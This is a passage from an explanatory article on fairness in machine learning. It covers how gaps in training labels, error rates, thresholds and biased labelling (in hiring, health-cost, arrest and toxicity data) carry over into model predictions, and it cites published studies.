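The firm's model has error rates of 0.10 and 0.12, so the gap in its predictions had to lie between −0.12 and 0.32. This range would be much narrower for an accurate model.

The model has to be accurate for both groups, though. Suppose group b made up only 2% of the applicants, with the same recorded rate of 0.40, and a model rejected all of them while making no errors in group a. Its overall accuracy would be 99.2%, but the gap in its predictions would be 0.50. Liu and colleagues are right that a small overall error rate can coexist with a lot of discrimination.

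Their experiments fit the limit better than independence. They used an existing method to give four real datasets new labels meant to have little or no gap between the sexes. Then they trained five types of model on the new labels and measured the gap in each model's predictions.

| Dataset | Gap in new labels | Gaps in predictions | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 0.007 | 0.092 to 0.248 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
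| Canadian census | 0.034 | 0.028 to 0.045 | 0.04 |
| German credit | 0.141 | 0.000 to 0.054 | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| Recidivism | 0.097 | 0.095 to 0.109 | 0.06 to 0.09 |

The gap was much larger in the predictions than in the labels for the Adult data, and much smaller for the German data. It was nearly the same in the other two datasets, which would be unlikely if the labels had no influence on the predictions. The Canadian models had the lowest error rates, and fewer errors leave less room for the gap to change.

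Shome and colleagues tested directly whether the gap in labels correlates with the gap in predictions. They trained four types of model on eight combinations of dataset and protected characteristic, 50 times each, with a different random sample of the data every time. The two gaps mostly rose and fell together when the training samples were smaller and the label gap varied more from run to run. The correlation weakened with larger samples, and they suggest that models with enough data learn to avoid some of the bias. That may be so, but large samples from one dataset overlap heavily, so the label gap barely varied and a correlation would have been hard to find.

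They found no clear correlation when they changed the number of features. The identity explains this, because features don't affect the label gap and can change the prediction gap only through the errors. A firm that checks its labels before training will therefore miss any disparity that comes from its choice of features.

### Equal error rates

The identity can also be written with the usual true and false positive rates. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, split the prediction gap into three parts. With p(g) for the recorded base rate of group g,

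prediction gap = p(a) × [TPR(a) − TPR(b)] + [1 − p(a)] × [FPR(a) − FPR(b)] + [p(a) − p(b)] × [TPR(b) − FPR(b)].

For the firm's model, the difference in true positive rates (0.90 versus 0.75) contributes 0.075, the difference in false positive rates (0.10 versus 0.033) contributes 0.033, and the label gap contributes 0.072. These sum to 0.18. The split isn't unique, because exchanging the roles of the groups gives 0.06, 0.04 and 0.08.

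If the model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels, the first two parts vanish and

prediction gap = label gap × (TPR − FPR).

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, the firm's gap would shrink from 0.10 in the labels to 0.06 in the predictions. If the labels have a gap, an imperfect model with equal error rates across groups always has a smaller one.

In the extreme case, the gap in predictions disappears because the model selects people no better than chance. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* describes an invented bank where 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay their mortgages on time. The bank's model selects 30% of those who repay and 30% of those who don't, in both age groups, so TPR − FPR and the gap in predictions are both zero.

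Error rates can also differ widely between groups when the gap in predictions is small. Rivas and Frank prove that two groups with equal rates of positive predictions can differ by any amount in their true positive rates. They also trained a small neural network to predict high incomes in the Adult data, with and without a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The limit reduced the prediction gap from 0.183 to 0.100. The true positive rate was 0.087 higher for men without the limit and 0.087 higher for women with it (averages over three runs). With the limit, the network missed a larger share of high-income men than of high-income women, although men still received more positive predictions overall.

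### The accuracy cost of demographic parity

If the prediction gap is zero, the limit on the change in the gap becomes

e(a) + e(b) ≥ |label gap|.

A model that satisfies demographic parity must make errors if the recorded base rates differ between groups. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that for any such model, however it transforms the features, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the label gap. At least one group therefore has an error rate of at least half that gap. The paper also covers approximate parity, where the sum is at least the label gap minus the size of the remaining prediction gap.

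For the hiring firm, the minimum is 0.10. The firm could reach it by accepting 10 more people in group b, rejecting 10 more in group a, or doing 5 of each. If the groups are equal in size, each option lowers overall accuracy by five percentage points. If they are unequal, the way to achieve parity with the fewest errors is to make all of them in the smaller group, so a minority can have a high error rate even when overall accuracy falls only slightly.

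This loss of accuracy is measured against the labels. If the 10 extra people from group b are the qualified ones whom the evaluators marked down, the model's predictions match the labels less often but are correct for everyone. If they are unqualified, the recorded accuracy is the same, and the firm could not use its files to tell the two models apart.

The minimum can also be a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost by enforcing parity in practice. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on the Adult data, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, a label gap of 0.197. They then added a second network that predicted people's sex from the first network's internal features, and trained the first network to make those predictions fail. The table shows the results as they gave this second goal more weight.

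| Weight | Prediction gap | Summed group error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

The original network's summed error was 0.275, well above the minimum of 0.197, so the theorem did not require it to become less accurate. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and raised overall error by less than one percentage point. A model that already makes errors can often reduce its gap by making different errors rather than more of them. Raising the weight to 50 reduced accuracy much more and barely narrowed the gap further.

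A model can also reach parity by ignoring the features. Liu and colleagues found that one of their models for German credit approved every applicant. It had no gap, and its error rate was 30%, the share of applicants labeled as not approved in the data.

### Scores and thresholds

The label gap has a simpler relationship to scores than to yes-or-no predictions. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the gap between the average scores equals the label gap. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this by adding up the scores. Among the people in one group with score s, a share s have the positive label, so their scores add up to the number of positives among them. The group's total score therefore equals its number of positives, and dividing both by the group's size shows that its average score equals its base rate.

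This holds whether or not the score is informative. A model that gave a score of 0.50 to everyone in group a and 0.40 to everyone in group b would be calibrated on the firm's files, and so would one that predicted every recorded label perfectly. If part of the label gap comes from unfair evaluators, a score calibrated to their labels reproduces that part too.

A threshold can change the gap a great deal. Suppose a calibrated model scores 50 people in group a at 0.8 and the other 50 at 0.2. In group b, it scores 60 people at 0.6 and 40 at 0.1. The average scores are 0.50 and 0.40, which match the groups' rates of positive labels because the model is calibrated. But at a threshold of 0.5, the firm accepts 50 people from group a and 60 from group b, so the gap goes from 0.10 to −0.10. The 60 people accepted from group b are just above the threshold, and 24 of them have a negative recorded label.

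In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give an example in which the threshold enlarges the gap instead. A company has hired 51% of male and 49% of female applicants, and its model's only input is sex. The calibrated scores are 0.51 for men and 0.49 for women, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts every man and no woman, which widens the gap from 0.02 to 1.

They define a person's "margin complement" as their final prediction, 1 or 0, minus their score. The prediction gap is the gap in average scores plus the gap in average margin complements. In their example, the prediction gap is 0.02 + [0.49 − (−0.49)] = 1. For a calibrated score, a group's average margin complement equals its false positives minus its false negatives, both as shares of the group, so this is the same identity as before, with the errors coming from the threshold.

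Plecko and Bareinboim also prove a causal version of this result. Given a standard causal diagram and an optimal score, the direct, indirect and confounded effects of group membership are the same for the score as for the label, so any change in these effects between the label and the final prediction must come from the threshold. This matters where the law permits disparities through some routes but not others, since a company might be able to justify the disparity in its labels but not the extra disparity that its threshold added.

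### From the firm's files to new applicants

All the gaps so far describe 200 old files, but the firm wants to know about future applicants. If they come from the same population, the files are a sample and the gap in them may be too high or too low by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent outcomes is likely to be from its expected value. Zhang and colleagues apply it to each group and combine the results:

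P(|population label gap − sample label gap| ≤ t) > 1 − 4 exp(−m t²), where m = n(a) × n(b) / n.

Here n(a) and n(b) are the group sizes and n is their total. With 100 people in each group, m is 50. Setting the last term to 0.05 gives t = 0.30, so with 95% confidence the population's label gap is within 0.30 of the firm's 0.10. This bound is very loose, partly because the inequality allows for the worst case. A conventional confidence interval would be about ±0.14. When one group is much larger than the other, m is close to the size of the smaller group, so adding files from group a alone soon stops helping.

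Predictions need a wider margin than labels because the firm picked its model for fitting these particular files, and among many candidate rules some will fit by luck. A bound for the chosen model therefore has to hold for every candidate. If the firm chooses from a finite set of H rules, Zhang and colleagues replace the last term with 4H² exp(−m t²). For infinite sets they use the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can divide into yes and no in every possible way. It is 11 for rules that compare a weighted sum of ten features with a threshold.

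The table gives the margin t at 95% confidence, calculated from their formulas for groups of equal size.

| Number of files | Recorded labels | Model chosen from 1,000 rules | Model chosen from weighted sums of ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 20,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Combining this margin with the identity gives their main theorem. With probability at least 1 minus the last term,

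|population prediction gap| ≤ |label gap + error bias| + t,

where the label gap and the error bias come from the training files. The firm therefore has to check the sum of the two. A label gap of zero isn't enough if the errors are lopsided, and balanced errors aren't enough if the labels have a gap.

The theorem is weakest for flexible models. A model that memorises its training files makes no errors on them, so its measured error bias is zero, but it may make many errors on new applicants, unevenly split between groups. Such a model comes from a set of rules so large that t exceeds any possible gap. The firm can measure the bias more reliably on files kept out of training. The model's predictions on those files are independent of one another, so the margins in the first column apply however complicated the model is.

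### When the gap measures discrimination

The identity holds by arithmetic, and the bounds require only that the files be drawn independently from the same population as future applicants. Zhang and colleagues need their causal assumptions only to treat the gap as the effect of switching everyone's group.

The analysis assumes that hidden influences are independent, that the causal graph has no loops, and that nothing in the graph causes group membership. The last assumption might fail for religion. If people from one region more often belong to a certain religion and also have worse schools, part of the gap between religions comes from the region, and switching everyone's religion would not remove that part.

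Zhang and colleagues also assume that the label doesn't affect the other variables. They model deployment by replacing the old decision-maker with the trained model and leaving the rest of the causal system unchanged. That wouldn't work if the old decisions had shaped the features, for example if past hiring decisions determined how much experience people had. Zhang and colleagues say that this assumption and the one about the causes of group membership are easy to relax.

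Someone who considers some effects of group membership legitimate can still use the identity for the total gap, but would need a different measure of discrimination.

### Cleaning the labels and adjusting the model

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data so that they would know the true gap. They fitted a causal model to the Adult data and treated it as the real population, in which the gap between men and women was 0.13. They then drew 100 training sets from this population at each of three sample sizes and trained models to predict income.

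Models trained without any cleaning roughly reproduced the population's gap. Decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions, had average gaps between 0.130 and 0.139 on the whole population. Support vector machines, which separate the two classes with a boundary, had gaps between 0.120 and 0.150.

The researchers then used massaging to relabel people until the gap in the training data was almost gone, and trained decision trees on the result. They wanted the final gap to be at most 0.05.

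| Sample size | Gap in relabelled data | Gap in predictions | Gap in predictions after adjusting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.068 | 0.015 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.067 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.061 | 0.013 |

At a sample size of 2,000, relabelling cut the data gap to 0.001, but about half of the original disparity remained in the predictions. This was probably not due to chance, since the figure was nearly as high with 10,000 people. The identity implies that the trees' errors against the new labels favoured men. One plausible reason is that relabelling does not change the features, which still differ between the sexes.

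To adjust the model, the researchers changed some of its predictions at random, with a different probability for each group. In the hiring example, group b has 8 fewer positive predictions than positive recorded labels. The firm could make up the difference by changing each of the group's 68 negative predictions to positive with a probability of about 0.12, which would change about 8 of them. Most of the 68 people have a negative recorded label, so about 7 of the 8 changes would create false positives and 1 would correct an error.

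After this adjustment, the firm's gap would be 0.10, the same as in its labels. Balancing the errors removes only the part of the gap that the model added, so Zhang and colleagues relabelled the data first. The method also requires the firm to know each new applicant's group, and it randomly treats some people with identical files differently. The researchers chose it as a simple way to test the theory and note that other methods of balancing error rates could replace it.

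### Why changing the features breaks the guarantee

For comparison, the researchers tried a method that changes the features in the training data instead of the labels, so that the features contain less information about sex. With a sample of 2,000 people, this method also reduced the data gap to 0.001. After the researchers adjusted the model's errors as before, the gap in predictions was still 0.095. With a sample of 10,000, it was 0.107.

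The theorem assumes that the training files and new applicants come from the same population. Relabelling doesn't violate this assumption, because it leaves the features in the files unchanged and the model never uses a new applicant's label. The gap in predictions should therefore be the same for new applicants as for the files, apart from sampling error. If it is small on the files, it will probably be small among new applicants too.

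This link does not hold when the training features have been altered. Suppose 50% of group a and 30% of group b score at least 60 on the firm's test. The firm raises the recorded scores of group b until 50% of the group also reaches 60, and then trains a model that accepts anyone with 60 or more. On the altered files, the gap is zero. But new applicants from group b have unaltered scores, so the model accepts 30% of them and 50% of group a, a gap of 0.20.

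The firm could avoid this by altering each new applicant's score in the same way before using the model, so that new applicants match the training files again. The experiment applied the model to the original population, so the 0.095 is the result of repairing only the training data. Altering features might still work if the same alteration is made before every later prediction.

Zhang and colleagues place reweighing in the same category. This method gives some people more weight in training so that each group has the same weighted share of positives, which would be 45% in the firm's files. If a model trained this way had the same true and false positive rates as the one at the start of this section, it would accept 46% of group a and 36% of group b on the weighted files, a gap of 0.10. Among new applicants, who have no weights, the gap would still be 0.18.

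## Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Comparing a model's predictions with the recorded labels does not show how the model treats people whose labels are wrong. Working that out requires an assumption about how the labeling errors arise. The simplest is that evaluators flip labels at random, at a rate that depends only on a person's true label and group.

### How flips change the scores

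For a given group, let r1 be the false negative rate of the labels (true positives recorded as negative) and r0 their false positive rate. For the hiring firm's group b, r1 is 0.2 and r0 is 0. Let q be the probability that someone with certain features is qualified, and q′ the probability that this person's file has a positive label. The earlier formula for a group's recorded rate also holds among people with the same features:

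q′ = (1 − r1) × q + r0 × (1 − q) = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1) × q.

A model that has enough data and can tell the groups apart will learn q′, which for group b is 0.8q. If the firm accepts people whose score is at least t, it accepts those with

q ≥ (t − r0) / (1 − r0 − r1),

provided that r0 + r1 is below 1. Above 1, the labels are wrong so often that better applicants get lower scores. With a threshold of 0.5, members of group b need a true probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, while members of group a need only 0.5. The table shows the true probability that a person needs under other flip rates.

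| Positives flipped (r1) | Negatives flipped (r0) | Needed at threshold 0.5 | Needed at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.83 | nobody qualifies |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

"Nobody qualifies" appears because no one's score can exceed 1 − r1. At the hiring firm, even a member of group b who is certain to be qualified scores only 0.8, so a threshold of 0.85 would exclude the whole group. In the last row, equal mistakes in both directions cancel out at a threshold of 0.5, but they raise the bar at higher thresholds and lower it at lower ones. A firm that raises its threshold for budget reasons can therefore put a group at a disadvantage if evaluators were less careful with that group's files, even if they never favoured one direction.

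### When the bias does not reach the predictions

Suppose the features determine the true label, so q is always 1 or 0. Then q′ is 1 − r1 for qualified people and r0 for everyone else. If both flip rates are below one half, a threshold of 0.5 still separates these two values, and the best yes-or-no rule is the same as with correct labels. The firm's model would accept all 50 qualified people in group b, including the 10 whom the evaluators mislabeled.

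But the scores do change. Qualified people score 1 in group a and 0.8 in group b. If the firm fills 50 interview places from the top of the ranking, every place goes to group a.

This protection also requires enough data. Suppose a model judges each applicant by the majority label of five past applicants with the same features. If all five were qualified, evaluators will still have marked down at least three of them about 6% of the time when the flip rate is 0.2, and about 32% of the time when it is 0.4.

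Even if the features don't settle the label completely, the biased labels leave predictions unchanged as long as nobody in group b has a true probability between the old cut-off of 0.5 and the new one of 0.625. If many people fall in that range, a modest label bias can produce a larger gap in predictions. Suppose each group has 40 people who are 90% likely to be qualified, 20 who are 60% likely and 40 who are 5% likely, which makes 50 qualified people per group, as before. In group b the three scores become 0.72, 0.48 and 0.04, so the model accepts 40 people, compared with 60 in group a. It accepts 48 of the 50 qualified people in group a and 36 of the 50 in group b.

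When label flips depend on the features, predicting the majority label can add to the evaluators' mistakes instead of correcting them. Suppose the features determine who is qualified, but the evaluators distrust one college when the applicant is from group b. Of 16 qualified members of group b who went there, the evaluators label 10 as unqualified. The model then gives all 16 a score of 6/16 = 0.375 and rejects them, including the six whom the evaluators had treated fairly.

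In every case below, the evaluators mark down 10 people and the gap in the recorded labels is 0.10. The threshold is 0.5.

| How the markdowns arise | Accepted in group a | Accepted in group b | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, features settle the true label | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| At random, with 20 borderline people per group | 60 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 10 of the 16 qualified people from one college | 50 | 34 | 0.16 |
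| All 10 qualified people from one college | 50 | 40 | 0.10 |

So the amount of bias that reaches the predictions depends on the size of the label gap, how well the features predict the true label, and whether the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn.

### Which mistakes could have produced the records

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, study the flip model in general form. They imagine a fair world whose data nobody can see, and a biased process that turns it into the data people have. Their first theorem is that if flips depend only on group and true label, the recorded probability in each group is a linear function of the true one, and the distribution of features doesn't change. The formula above is that linear function. (Selective labels follow a different pattern, since they multiply the odds of a positive label.)

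The theorem implies that undoing the flips never changes the order of people within a group. A corrected score would therefore lead to the same decisions as a separate threshold for each group on the uncorrected score. At the hiring firm, the right threshold for group b would be 0.4, which is 0.8 × 0.5. But setting that threshold requires knowing the flip rate, and Favier and colleagues show that whenever one set of flip rates could explain the records, others could too. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with the same problem. The method builds the four flip rates into a model's training, but if it has to learn the rates and the model together, there is no unique best solution, and some of the solutions may be biased.

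An assumption about what the fair world looks like can still rule out some explanations. One such assumption is that the groups have equal base rates. Another, which Favier and colleagues call "We're All Equal", is that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group. Under this second assumption, the two groups' recorded probabilities must be linearly related. Favier and colleagues give a small invented dataset as an example.

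| Highest degree | Men with positive label | Women with positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (0.75) | 4 of 8 (0.50) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (1.00) | 6 of 9 (0.67) |

The women's rate is two thirds of the men's at every education level, as would happen if equally educated men and women were equally qualified but evaluators labeled a third of the qualified women unqualified.

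Men and women could not have equal true base rates given these numbers. No man with a bachelor's degree has a positive label and every man with a doctorate does, so no man's label can have been flipped, and the true base rate for men must be the recorded 45/63, or 0.71. The rate of positive labels among women with doctorates means that evaluators marked down at most a third of qualified women, so the true base rate for women is at most (10/37) / (2/3), or 0.41.

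The argument treats small counts as exact probabilities, and Favier and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has such exact knowledge in practice and that real bias probably depends on the features. Still, the argument shows that random flips limit how certain a model's predictions can be for the group whose labels are flipped, so unusually uncertain predictions for one group may be a sign that the model is learning from biased labels.

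They use the flip model to explain a pattern in earlier simulations by Wick and colleagues. As label bias increased, a standard model's agreement with the biased labels fell, then rose again past a certain point. If evaluators marked down every qualified member of group b, the recorded label would be negative for the whole group. A model could then predict that group's labels perfectly just by recognising its members, and it would look accurate to the firm even though the discrimination was complete.

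### Experiments with injected flips

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested random flips on real data by changing 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. They trained models with no fairness adjustments and compared the predictions with the original labels of people outside the training data. They repeated each experiment ten times.

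Five of the datasets were tables: the Adult census data, the COMPAS data, violent crime rates in US communities, employment in a US census survey (Folktables), and German credit. The other two were medical images, one set of chest X-rays and one of skin conditions. A positive label is always the more favourable one for the person, such as not reoffending in the COMPAS data. A diagnosis counts as favourable because it leads to treatment. The table gives average true positive rates when none, 20% and all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels are changed to negative.

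| Data | Groups compared | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | men, women | 0.61, 0.61, 0.60 | 0.53, 0.40, 0.05 |
| Adult | married, not married | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.29, 0.22, 0.02 |
| COMPAS | white, Black | 0.85, 0.76, 0.22 | 0.68, 0.55, 0.07 |
| Crime | white, other | 0.90, 0.89, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.50, 0.18 |
| Folktables | white, other | 0.83, 0.82, 0.75 | 0.79, 0.77, 0.66 |
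| German credit | over 25, 25 or younger | 0.89, 0.88, 0.79 | 0.82, 0.78, 0.54 |
| Chest X-rays | men, women | 0.46, 0.49, 0.52 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.03 |
| Skin images | lighter, darker skin | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.61, 0.53, 0.42 |

These figures come from neural networks for the images and, for the other data, from logistic regression, a standard model that bases its predictions on a weighted sum of the features. Ceccon and colleagues found broadly similar results with two other types of model.

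Flipping 20% of positive labels, the hiring firm's rate, lowered the true positive rate for high-income women from 0.53 to 0.40 without affecting men. With all positives flipped, the formula implies that no one in the group should pass, but most of the models still accepted a few people and some accepted many, because the models did not receive group membership as an input and had to infer it from other features. Where those features predicted group membership poorly, as in the COMPAS and Folktables data, the flipped labels also harmed predictions for the other group.

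Ceccon and colleagues mostly report the difference between the two groups' true positive rates, which can hide the harm. In the COMPAS data, when every positive label was flipped, the model no longer correctly identified most of the people in either group who would not reoffend. Yet the difference fell slightly, from 0.17 with the original labels to 0.15.

They compared label bias with underrepresentation, which people often blame for unfair models. To test underrepresentation, they left the labels unchanged and removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. Removing 80% made no statistically significant difference to the gap in true positive rates in any dataset. Removing the whole group widened the gap between the sexes in the Adult data (from 0.08 to 0.21) and in the chest X-rays (from 0.01 to 0.06), but narrowed the gap for marital status (from 0.36 to 0.29).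 Relabelling a fifth of the high-income women in the Adult data gave women a true positive rate of 0.40, about the same as the 0.41 they had when all women were removed from the training data.

A group with biased labels might be better off if it were left out of the training data. With 20% of positives flipped, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in true positive rates in six of the eight comparisons, but most of these differences are smaller than their variation between repetitions. The clearest difference is for marital status, where leaving the group out narrowed the gap by 0.13 (±0.06), but it also narrowed the gap by 0.07 (±0.05) when the labels were correct.

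The true positive rates themselves give somewhat better support in the COMPAS data. The rate for Black defendants was 0.72 when the training data included none of them, and 0.55 when it included all of them but a fifth of their positive labels were wrong. The two models were about equally accurate across all defendants, so the higher rate probably came with more mistaken predictions that someone would not reoffend.

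Under the flip model, leaving group b out of the training data can work if people with the same features are equally likely to be qualified in both groups. A model trained only on group a then learns q and applies it to everyone, while a model trained on the biased labels learns 0.8q for group b. But a model trained on one group will misjudge the other if the features relate differently to qualification in the two groups, as the performance measure did in Liu and colleagues' four-person example. That may be why leaving women out did harm in the Adult data.

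Ceccon and colleagues caution against treating their results as a reason to neglect inclusion. They suggest using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups to test models, because a test on data with the same biased labels as the training data would probably miss the problem. Li and colleagues simulated projects that collect labels gradually. When the labels were biased, collecting more of them could make the model's bias worse, and comparing recorded error rates to find the disadvantaged group could identify the wrong group.

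Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile" that summarises a dataset in three numbers: the difference in group sizes, how much better a model separates positives from negatives in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one, and how well the features predict group membership. They use the second number as a sign of label bias. In nearly every dataset it rose as they flipped more labels, but in the COMPAS data it barely rose. Like the firm's files, this number may not distinguish bias from real differences between groups, as they concede. They flipped labels at random, so the experiments reveal little about evaluators who distrust a particular college. They also treat the original labels as correct, although those in the COMPAS data may already be biased.

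### Health spending in place of health

A label can also be accurate but measure something other than what the model is meant to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race as an input.

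The researchers had the program's scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the extra care automatically. At that percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

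The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor even when insured, and that mistrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients receive. A program that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are, and collecting more spending data would not correct this.

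To see how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. Black patients' share of those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no program could know in advance, so it's better to read 46.5% as a measure of the problem than as a target for a new program.

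They also trained three new models on the same patients and features, changing only the label. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table covers the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
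| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. Whether that counts as a loss of accuracy depends on the purpose of the extra care. A health system that only wanted to save money could still defend using total costs as the label, although Obermeyer and colleagues point out that such programs mainly prevent medical crises and don't reduce costs in general.

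Human review did little to fix the problem. Doctors could enrol patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of those who joined the program were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same score would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, this excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

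That remedy requires a better label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, examined what can be done with only the cost label, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained one model to predict costs from 150 features and another to predict costs from the 128 that describe current health, leaving out past costs and demographic information. At every program size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more Black patients. The extra features had mostly helped the larger model predict spending.

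Choosing a less biased label is still the more direct fix, and it may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a measure called AEquity on 1,024 patients from the same kind of claims data, half of them Black and half white, and reports that a sample of this size is enough to choose the least biased of the three labels in the table.

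### Arrests in place of crime

Arrest records, such as those in the COMPAS data, are another stand-in label. In the flip model, r1 is now the share of offenders whom the police do not arrest. A high r1 favours a group because it lowers the risk scores of people who do reoffend.

For some offences, there is evidence that arrest data exaggerate crime by Black people. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at higher rates than white people who did the same, because police were concentrated in certain areas. Violent crime seems to be different, as *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that arrest rates for assaults and robbery were generally higher for white offenders. One explanation discussed in the paper is that police put fewer resources into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims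 are Black. On its own, this pattern would make a score trained on arrests too low for Black defendants, which would harm victims, who are often Black themselves.

The same study found that arrest rates also varied widely by type of offence and by place, and that the apparent effect of race changed in strength and even direction depending on which crimes the analysis included. A single pair of flip rates per group therefore describes arrest data poorly, which weakens any correction that relies on one. According to the study, models trained on arrests may severely underestimate the risk of reoffending for some offenders, such as sex offenders.

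Differences in policing also explain why adding an informative feature, such as a person's neighbourhood, can make predictions worse. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future. Yet a model that uses neighbourhood and is trained on arrests will give that person the higher score, because the police are more likely to make another arrest there.

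Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a general result. Suppose a model predicts the recorded label from some features X, and someone considers adding a feature Z. Their theorem is equivalent to

change in squared error on the true label = V − 2C.

Here V is how much the larger model's predictions vary among people with the same X, and C is how much those predictions vary together with the true label. Adding Z helps only if C is more than half of V, which means C must be positive, since V cannot be negative. If Z has a simple linear effect on the predictions, adding it does harm whenever Z is related to the recorded and true labels in opposite directions, or is unrelated to the true label. If the recorded label differs from the true one only by independent random noise, more information generally helps.

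The difficulty is that C depends on the true label. For 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on new arrests but had to simulate new crimes. When they assumed that people in heavily policed areas offend less than others with the same age and record, a model that used only age and past arrests did better than one that also used the neighbourhood's level of policing. When they assumed that such people offend sufficiently more, the larger model did better. Arrest data cannot show which assumption is right, so someone who builds such a model has to defend one of them on other grounds.

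### Toxicity ratings and dialect

Social media companies detect abusive posts with models trained on posts that people have rated for toxicity. A positive label is again unfavourable, since it can get a post removed. If raters mark 20% of the harmless posts in one dialect as toxic, r0 is 0.2, and the model will flag a post in that dialect when its true probability of being toxic reaches 0.375 instead of 0.5.

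African American English is the best-studied case. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained one model on each of five collections of tweets that people had rated for hate speech or abuse. All five models predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in tweets written in African American English than in those written in Standard American English. This gap in predictions doesn't by itself show that the ratings were wrong, because the two sets of tweets might have differed in content.

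Sap and colleagues came closer to showing this in an experiment the same year. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that they told some raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, and those raters were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweets were the same, so at least part of the problem lay in how people read them. Models trained on such ratings were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive.

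These mistakes are unlikely to be random. Raters react to particular words and spellings, which are also the model's input features, so the case resembles that of the evaluators who distrusted one college. A model can learn to associate a word with toxicity and then flag harmless posts that the original raters would have let through.

*Harm Is Behavioural* also summarises a later study of which raters make these mistakes. In that 2022 study, by Sap and colleagues, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. But the relationship may be weak for any one rating. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), the correlation between such beliefs and rating posts in the dialect as racist was only 0.089. Screening out the most prejudiced raters might therefore remove only a small part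 of the bias, especially if many of the others don't know the dialect.

The problem also persists beyond the early datasets. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) tested tools on YouTube and Twitter text and on transcripts of spoken interviews. The study controlled statistically for grammar, vocabulary and meaning to isolate the effect of the dialect's expressions. Most of the tools were still biased against those expressions.

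## Features that reveal group membership

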